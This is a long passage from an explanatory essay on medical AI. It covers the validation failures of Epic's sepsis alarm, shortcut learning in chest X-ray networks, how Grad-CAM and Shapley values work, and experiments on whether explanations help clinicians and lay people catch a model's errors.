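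A better AUC also does not establish that patients do better. The 2026 studies did not measure the effect on deaths. The most encouraging result comes from a randomised study of version 1 in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital if staff could see the alert. The alerts also went to pharmacists, who may have helped to speed up the antibiotics. At another hospital, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced an alert, but Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may simply have begun to diagnose milder cases. The alarm had little chance to help patients at one large health system, where staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

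### The argument that testing is enough

The researchers found out how badly the model worked from its scores and the patients' records, without needing its weights. This is the attraction of what Holm calls the Validation View. On this view, a clinician may rely on an opaque model if it has passed the kind of testing that medicine demands of drugs and devices. On the opposing Explanation View, the clinician also needs to understand why the model produced its output.

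The philosopher Alex John London gave the Validation View its best-known defence in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen quote him as saying that medicine's knowledge of causes "is in its infancy", and that doctors often act on associations nobody can explain. He argues that theories about why a treatment works have often proved less reliable than careful trials of whether it works. If so, choosing a less accurate model because it comes with a satisfying explanation of its reasoning exposes patients to avoidable errors. Other writers in the review note that doctors prescribe metformin for diabetes and acetaminophen for pain, and perform gastric bypass for obesity, without fully knowing why these treatments work.

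The comparison with drugs is a good one, and anyone who accepts it should object to how Epic released its first model. A new drug reaches patients only after trials, and regulators can withdraw it, whereas Epic's alarm reached hundreds of hospitals without an independent test.

Defenders of opaque models extend the argument to devices such as MRI scanners. Most doctors who order MRI scans could not explain how the scanner produces an image, and nobody thinks they should stop ordering them. I find this less persuasive than the comparison with drugs. Doctors don't understand the scanner only because they lack the training. Physicists do understand it, and textbooks list the known causes of misleading images, such as metal implants or a patient who moves. A radiologist can also look at the scan and disagree with a colleague about it, whereas a sepsis score of 7 gives her nothing to look at.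 The MRI example shows that a doctor can use a tool without understanding it, provided that someone else does and has told her when it fails.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that explanations can do harm. Readers tend to interpret them as causal even when the model has learned only correlations. A clinician may trust the output too much when the explanation fits her beliefs, or dismiss a correct prediction when the explanation conflicts with what she knows. The paper argues that trust should rest on validation and on impact studies, which examine whether using the model changes the decisions that doctors and patients make together. Version 2 has so far met only part of that standard.

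The asthma rule is a hard case for this position. Doctors were right to distrust it even though it probably predicted hospital deaths correctly. Validation would not have revealed the problem, because the pneumonia model would have passed with the rule in place at any hospital that rushed people with asthma to intensive care. Testing is good at catching errors that show up in the test data, but it misses a fault that the training and test data share.

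### What an average leaves out

One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that the comparison with lithium fails because test results describe a group, while a clinician treats one patient. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors she has weighed, so she can hold back if her patient is very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with an opaque model by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. Their answer is fair when the developer publishes the make-up of that data, but developers often don't.

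Tests can narrow the problem by reporting results separately for each group. Tuttle and colleagues found that version 2 caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 cases. A doctor who knows this will be less reassured when the alarm doesn't go off for a 25-year-old, even without an explanation of the score. But the researchers divided patients by age, sex and race, not by medication. No one has separately tested the alarm on patients who take beta-blockers, so for the woman on a beta-blocker, a note that a normal pulse had lowered her score would be more useful than a more precise AUC.

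Accuracy also varies between hospitals, far more than critics think a drug's effect does. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example from Thailand, where a model for diabetic eye disease that had surpassed specialists during training could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting. To catch 60% of cases, version 2 of Epic's model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many patients whom Michigan's would catch. This seems to me a reason for more testing rather than for explanation, because a score can come with a sensible explanation at both hospitals and still be wrong more often at one. But a hospital cannot rely on another's test results, and has to repeat its own test when its patients or the software change.

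A clinician may also owe the patient a reason, as Holm argues about decisions that the two make together. "The model is usually right" gives them little to discuss. This objection is strongest when a model ranks treatments, and weaker when an alarm prompts a nurse to examine someone, because the examination provides its own reasons. But if the alarm doesn't go off and the patient waits, there may be no examination, and nobody can give the patient a reason for the delay.

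*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* objects to London on his own terms. It argues that accuracy helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with the output, so a less accurate model that people understand may produce better results than a more accurate one that they misread or ignore. The neglected alerts make this plausible, but only a trial comparing outcomes with the two kinds of model in use could settle it.

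### Whether reading or editing the model would have worked sooner

Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but whoever places such an order already suspects an infection. If Epic had published the weights in 2018, a critical reader might have seen that these orders raised the score and found the leakage years before Kamran and colleagues did.

She could also have missed the fault, because any doctor would expect a higher risk for patients on antibiotics, but not a lower one for people with asthma. To spot it, a reader has to ask when each piece of information enters the record. She could not have learned from the weights how much of the accuracy depended on the orders, or that the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Explanations attached to each alarm might have helped staff notice that the alarms kept repeating their own suspicions, but would not have helped the 44 patients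 in every 1,000 admissions who had sepsis and set off no alarm.

The test could also have come sooner. Wong and Otles's group used less than eleven months of data, and a hospital could have run the model silently before turning on its alerts, as Mass General Brigham later did with version 2. The test came late because no one was required to test the model before hospitals bought and used it.

Editing the model would have achieved less. A hospital with access to the weights could have set the antibiotic weight to zero, much as a physician has since edited a model of sepsis in children, and the alarm would have stopped reacting to antibiotic orders. But Kamran and colleagues' figure of 0.47 is a rough guide to how the edited alarm would have performed, because it covers the hours before any such order, when the score did not distinguish patients at risk from the rest. Version 1 needed replacing,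 and hospitals have been slow to do it. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 still used version 1.

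## Heat maps on chest X-rays and the limits of post-hoc explanation

Asthma and antibiotic orders were named inputs that anyone inspecting the model could look up. An X-ray network instead learns unnamed patterns from pixels during training. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, which predict the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Developers often add a heat map to show which parts of an image influenced the output. Several research groups have found X-ray networks using shortcuts, and their studies show how much a heat map can reveal.

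### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A model trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from these two sources, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

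The higher figure was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have given an AUC of 0.861. Tested on each hospital separately, the network had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two hospitals.

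To test whether a pneumonia network would exploit such a difference, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the percentage at each of the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

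The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on those from Indiana. Making pneumonia more common at the NIH instead had a similar effect. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

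The researchers also made heat maps for the network that recognised hospitals. On some images the brightest spot was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital. The maps divided each X-ray into 49 squares, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

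Another clue was spread across the whole image. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners stored X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. A network could tell these images from ward images without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the inversion could help a network predict it. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images themselves.

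### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such detectors. Their positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and their negative ones from the NIH. The AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images all came from one region. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the first set of networks lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second about 60%.

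*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* found a similar drop. For networks trained on combined datasets, 94% to 100% of positive results were correct on familiar data, but only 10% to 61% were correct on other datasets.

The heat maps were more useful here than in the pneumonia study. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then edited X-rays to check whether these areas affected the predictions. In one pair of images, they swapped the side markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without it, but fell only from above 99.9% to 98.8% for the patient with it. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size,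 and almost none changed the output as much as the markers did.

Shoulder position also affected the prediction, because shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in one negative patient's image to the top corners raised the predicted probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

These experiments went further than the heat maps, which had only suggested what to edit. A heat map cannot point to sharpness, since the whole image is sharp or blurred, but other methods can find shortcuts of this kind. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one possible shortcut separates positive from negative images in a dataset. Sharpness and contrast both separated them in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

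DeGrave and colleagues also question whether external validation is enough, because some shortcuts work at new hospitals too. For example, a network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, its external AUC will partly reflect sex. Zech and colleagues note that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well in tests at many hospitals but miss emergency patients who haven't been treated yet. Epic's first sepsis alarm had a similar fault because it reacted to antibiotic orders.

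### How Grad-CAM colours an image

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common ways to make a heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for small patterns and combine them into larger ones. The method works on a network that has already finished training:

1. The network turns the X-ray into a stack of small grids. Each grid has high values wherever the image contains one learned pattern. Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value in row i and column j of grid k.
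2. Grad-CAM takes the score y for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and calculates how fast y would change if each cell's value rose slightly. This rate is the gradient, ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of each grid, which gives the grid a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.
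5. Software stretches L to the size of the X-ray and colours the high values.

Suppose a network has three grids of four cells each. One responds to dense patches, one to side markers and one to clear lung. Their weights for pneumonia are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, respectively.

| Cell | Dense patch | Side marker | Clear lung | Weighted total | Value on the map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
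| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

A radiologist sees only the last column, as colours. The bright top left corner would rightly make her suspicious. But the bottom left and bottom right cells both look blank, so she could not tell that clear lung in the first had counted strongly against pneumonia, or that the second contained a dense patch whose effect the clear lung had cancelled out.

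Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values from their heat maps to show only what supports the chosen answer. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, evidence against "cat" probably comes from the dog. Removing negative values is less suitable for a doctor deciding whether to trust a low pneumonia score, because she needs to know what counted against pneumonia.

The map is also coarse, with a grid of 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. The weights are approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change, and removing a whole finding from the image may have a different effect.

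### How Shapley values divide a risk

The best-known method for tables of patient data is SHAP, which the sepsis example used. It is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Applied to a model, the rule adds the patient's features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

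Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient with neither fever nor low blood pressure, 30% with fever alone, 20% with low blood pressure alone, and 70% with both. Having both signs raises the predicted risk by 60 percentage points.

| Order | Fever adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fever first | 20 | 40 |
| Low blood pressure first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The shares are 35 and 25 points, which add up to 60. For n features, the general formula for the share of feature i is:

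φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is any group of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, each fraction is one half. The 46 features in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations, so software often has to estimate the shares.

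The explanation does not show that the two signs are much worse together. Alone, fever adds 20 points and low blood pressure adds 10, so without an interaction the risk would be 40%. The other 30 points appear only when the patient has both signs, and the method assigns 15 to each. A different model in which fever always adds 35 points and low blood pressure always adds 25 would produce the same explanation.

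The difference matters if the doctor wants to know what happens when the fever goes away. The predicted risk would fall from 70% to 20%, not to the 35% she might expect from the fever's 35-point share. A generalized additive model (GAM) with a term for the pair of inputs would show their interaction separately.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by gradually replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether the maps changed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports that several widely used methods, though not all, kept producing similar maps. Those maps mostly followed edges and textures in the image, so they could not have been faithful to what the network had learned.

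A second test is to change the image and measure the effect on the output. DeGrave and colleagues took 100 X-rays that their network had classed as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels that their heat maps rated most important. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did. The maps came from a method called expected gradients, which compares an X-ray with many reference images. The researchers got similar maps with a different set of reference images. This matters because a map that depends on an arbitrary setting is weak evidence about the network. For this network, at least, the maps contained information about what influenced the output.

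Researchers also compare maps with the areas that experts mark. In one mammography study described in the review, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within the marked lesion only 41% of the time. The figures for two newer variants, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, were 30% and 35%. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs. They drew a box around the brightest region of each map, and the result was wrong for 56.5% of images, including the 30.4% in which the network had named the wrong object. The other methods they tried on the same network did worse.

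Poor agreement between heat maps and experts, as in the mammography result, has two possible causes. The map may misrepresent what the network used, or the network may have used something outside the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about an earlier study in which heat maps on medical images failed to mark the disease. If a map of one of their own COVID-19 detectors highlighted a side marker that the network had used, the map would be faithful but would disagree with radiologists' markings. Comparing maps with such markings therefore measures whether an explanation is plausible to an expert, not whether it is faithful to the network.

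Different methods can also produce conflicting heat maps of the same image. One may highlight a mass in the lung while another highlights the edge of the X-ray. The 2026 review warns radiologists against choosing the map that fits their own impression, and advises them to consult test data, ask the vendor and judge the image for themselves.

Most studies don't test their explanations. The review cites a survey of radiology research from 2016 to early 2021, in which 179 studies of deep learning included explanations and only one formally measured their quality. In August 2026 the field still had no accepted standard for measuring it, so a hospital had no common measure for comparing two products that were both advertised as explainable.

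### Knowing where without knowing why

Even a perfectly faithful heat map gives only a location. Rudin objects that it shows nothing "except where the network is looking". Selvaraju and colleagues noticed the same limitation in Grad-CAM, their own heat-map method. It could find the cat in a photograph, but the coarse map did not make clear why the network had classified it as a tiger cat, so they combined Grad-CAM with a finer method that picked out details such as stripes and pointed ears.

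A bright area over a lung on a heat map is hard to interpret. The network may have responded to the cloudy tissue of pneumonia, to a chest tube or to the texture that a particular scanner gives an image. All three can lie in the same place, so a sharper map would not necessarily separate them.

Other methods try to name what the network responded to. One of them, testing with concept activation vectors, starts with a concept chosen by a person, such as the spiky edge of some lung tumours. Given images with and without the concept, the method finds the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two groups. It then measures how often moving in that direction raises the score for cancer. Radiologists already describe images in such terms, so the result is easier for them to use than a coloured region. But somebody must think of the concept first, as with asthma in the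 pneumonia network.

### When a map reassures

Researchers sometimes present a heat map as evidence that a network works properly. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* includes Grad-CAM heat maps of two slices from COVID-19 scans. According to the caption, they show that the model "is paying attention to relevant locations of the image".

A few heat maps that highlight the lungs are weak evidence that a network is sound, because the COVID-19 detectors that relied on side markers also produced some maps like these. A highlighted side marker is more informative, because a sound network should not rely on it.

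An unfaithful map can also happen to highlight the right place. According to the 2026 review, this is worse than a faithful map of a shortcut, because a radiologist cannot tell the unfaithful map from a good explanation by looking at it. She may feel more confident than if she had seen the score alone.

### What an approximate explanation is worth

Some critics think these problems are unavoidable. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one "would equal the original model" and make the original unnecessary. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a second model built to explain the first is completely faithful and people can understand it, the first was never really a black box. Otherwise, the second model is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. These researchers would rather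 have experts verify a model's predictions than try to explain them afterwards.

Rudin's argument proves that an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, but what remains can still be true. The shares of 35 and 25 points are exact, even though they leave out the interaction. It is also true that swapping the side marker raised this patient's predicted probability from one in a million to about half, and that statement is far shorter than a list of the network's roughly seven million parameters.

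The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the original model with a simpler one. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does this by hiding parts of an image, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. Grad-CAM uses the network's own gradients instead. It can still mislead, but whether it does so in a particular network has to be tested.

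Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations. They point out that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are not strictly true, and that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. In their view, a post-hoc explanation can still give users functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how the output will change when the input changes. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions.

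Functional understanding is a useful standard because researchers can measure it. They can show doctors an explanation, change one of the patient's findings, and ask the doctors to predict the new score. An explanation could pass this test without describing every step of the calculation. The Shapley shares in the fever example might fail it, even though the arithmetic is correct.

The comparison with human experts is less convincing. A doctor can ask a colleague what she would have concluded without the fever, and keep asking until the answer makes sense. A doctor cannot question a heat map this way. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but really fears for his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, cloudy lungs may justify a diagnosis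 of COVID-19 even if the network relied on the side marker. The radiologist would then be wrong to expect the network to detect when another patient's lungs are clear.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can help clinicians justify decisions. In another critical paper, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warn that an account of how a model reached an output does not show that anyone should accept it. This conceptual point is correct whatever experiments find. For example, a perfectly faithful explanation of a COVID-19 detector's output would often be a reason to reject that output. Hatherley and colleagues largely agree. They want clinicians to combine explanations with information about the training data, the system's reliability and its known weaknesses. Much of the justification would then come from that information rather than from the heat map.

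Boris Babic and colleagues go further and call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that satisfies people's wish to understand without improving their understanding. This is partly a psychological claim that needs experiments, and the studies Hatherley and colleagues cite conflict. In one, explanations with no real content produced as much trust as genuine ones, and in another, explanations increased deference. Other studies found that explanations reduced overreliance, or that radiologists made better decisions with heat maps. The results probably depend on the task and on how often the model is wrong.

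A heat map's usefulness also depends on who uses it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals, and their study supports this for people who audit a model. DeGrave's team knew how the datasets differed, could compare maps across many patients, and could edit X-rays to check their suspicions. A radiologist with one map for one patient can do little of this. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge later work by Adebayo's group suggesting that explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut the user does not already suspect. Afroogh and colleagues exclude debugging from their criticism. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about explanations for people who use a model's output, and much less about tools for people who build or inspect the model.

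Finding the shortcuts did not fix the detectors. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the network's design had little effect on performance, while better data had a large effect. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays, so that a model cannot predict the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

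## Three experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to audit a model, but a clinician at work has only one patient and one output to go on. Three research groups have tested whether an explanation helps people in that position. Each compared people who saw only a model's answer with people who also saw an explanation, and included cases in which the model was wrong.

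### Clinicians shown a deliberately biased model

US regulators had suggested that explanations would let clinicians notice when a model was biased. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an online experiment, which JAMA published in December 2023. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen.

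Each clinician read nine cases, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, in every case they separately judged pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) as possible causes. The first two cases came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did on their own. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

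In three of the six AI cases, the researchers deliberately biased the predictions. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. It had been trained to estimate age from the X-ray, and the researchers presented its output as a pneumonia score. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model, which tended to score overweight patients as having heart failure.

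The heat maps revealed these biases. They highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, for the age model and body fat for the weight model. The maps were therefore faithful, and a clinician who understood them had good reason to reject the prediction.

Without AI, clinicians made the correct judgement 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the figures with AI:

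| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat-map explanations recovered 2.2 of those points, a difference that chance could explain. If each judgement counts as a yes-or-no question, guessing would score about 50%, so the biased predictions removed about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged to be free of it. The clinicians were mainly accepting diagnoses that did not apply, as one would expect from biases that push scores up.

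Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the group had considered its explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong. It is less clear why they didn't. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so a highlighted collarbone may have meant nothing to them, in which case training might help.

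A less hopeful possibility is that clinicians who worked out that the map was showing age took it as supporting evidence, since pneumonia really is more common in old people, and heart failure in overweight people. That would make this bias harder to recognise than the asthma rule.

Clinicians might do better or worse in a hospital than in the experiment. The participants were young, with a median age of 34, and specialists in reading images might have got more out of the maps. Clinicians on a ward can also re-examine the patient. But they have less time, and Rohan Khera and colleagues argue in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie that time pressure is likely to make deference worse.

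### Lay people judging moles

Readers of a heat map have to work out what the highlighted region means, whereas a language model can put an explanation into words. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an image model's diagnosis of a skin condition. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can read images.

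In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, and half were of people with dark skin. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right about 10 of every participant's 12. Participants judged every image twice, once with the model's advice and once without it.

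Advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of advice.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Forms of advice that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made people follow the model more closely without helping them judge it. After adjustment for differences between participants, written explanations caused a loss 4.8 points larger than the bare prediction did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

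Written explanations still produced the highest average accuracy, because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a worse model, the two forms would produce equal average accuracy when 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of its predictions were correct. Above that level, written explanations, the more persuasive form, would give more correct answers in total, although people who got a wrong prediction would be worse off.

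Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but missing a melanoma can be fatal, while mistaking a harmless mole for one sends a worried person to the doctor unnecessarily. Most of the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since the images were evenly split between the two, that leaves a gain of only about one point for melanomas.

A separate image model made the diagnoses and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for them, so when a diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation still supported it. In one example, the image model mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation applied the usual warning signs to it, stating that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found few invented features in the explanations. More often, the explanations relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, which a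 lay reader would find hard to dispute.

Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, the written explanations they had rated poorly showed the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that vague or generic explanations were more convincing to non-experts. The prompt given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a different prompt might have produced less persuasive text.

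### Physicians and the same kinds of explanation

In a harder experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. The images covered 34 conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average. On the four conditions the researchers focused on, physicians working alone put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and anywhere on their list in 16.1%. With AI, those figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

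On average, the prediction without an explanation helped physicians most, raising the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for written explanations. Zewe describes this as clinicians performing best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with written explanations being much worse than the prediction alone or slightly better.

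Written explanations did more to strengthen the link between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured the correlation between the two, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. This is a looser relationship than calibration, in which a person is right in about 80% of the cases where she feels 80% sure. The correlation was 0.49 for physicians with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. The improvement held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other forms of advice then weakened the correlation.

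This could be useful, because a primary care doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. But a doctor whose confidence correlates highly with her accuracy can still be overconfident. For example, she might feel 90% sure on images she gets right 50% of the time and 80% sure on images she gets right 40% of the time. The estimated correlation is also imprecise, because only about a quarter of the physicians saw written explanations.

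Written explanations had the opposite effect on lay people. When the AI was wrong, the explanations weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Someone misled in this way sees less reason to ask a doctor for a second opinion.

These results come from a December 2025 preprint. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The published figures reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match the preprint's, at 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 points for lay people and 17.7 and 25.8 for physicians.

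### Whether the physicians really resisted wrong advice

Physicians' accuracy hardly changed on images that the AI got wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. They argue that a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion, while a physician checks it against a diagnosis she already has in mind.

Part of the result may be a floor effect, meaning that the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, or roughly 380 across the group. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, they would have given about 44 correct first answers that wrong advice could change, or 11 for each form of advice, and fewer still if the images that fooled the AI were also harder for people. Lay people got about 70% of their images right without help, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much further.

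Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference when most initial answers are wrong. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the AI suggests eczema, and the correct answer is Lyme disease. If she switches to eczema, she has deferred to a wrong prediction, but her score stays at zero. The lay experiment had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to match wrong advice gave up a correct answer.

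Xu and colleagues reply that when they gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, wrong advice misled the students more easily than the physicians. If the students' answers could get worse on this task, the physicians' answers could too, so the floor is unlikely to explain the whole result. The students were also more likely to be what the researchers call deferential participants, who never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people can fail on those images through ignorance as well as deference. Physicians who know more about skin disease will stay out of the deferential group if they recognise just one of the conditions.

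Deferential people were also worse at the task before they saw any advice. Among lay people, their unaided accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest. The same difficulty affects this finding, because the definition selects people who did badly on particular images, which would produce some of this gap even if nobody deferred. Even so, people who need the most help may well be the easiest to mislead, as Xu and colleagues conclude.

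The physicians also made little use of good advice. Their first diagnosis was correct about a third of the time with AI, although the AI was right about four times out of five. Many listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, which explains the larger gain when any of the three answers counted. Their apparent skill at rejecting wrong predictions may therefore be partly a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first. To separate the two, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong and when it was right.

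### Forming a view before seeing the advice

In both skin experiments, half of the participants gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's advice from the start, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and for physicians.

People did seem to defer more when the AI's advice came first. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, though chance could explain the difference. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

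The evidence for this recommendation is thin. The 153 physicians were split across four forms of explanation and two orders, with about 19 in each combination. A rise of 19 points therefore amounts to about four people. The final answers were also not fully comparable, because only half the physicians could still see the AI's advice.

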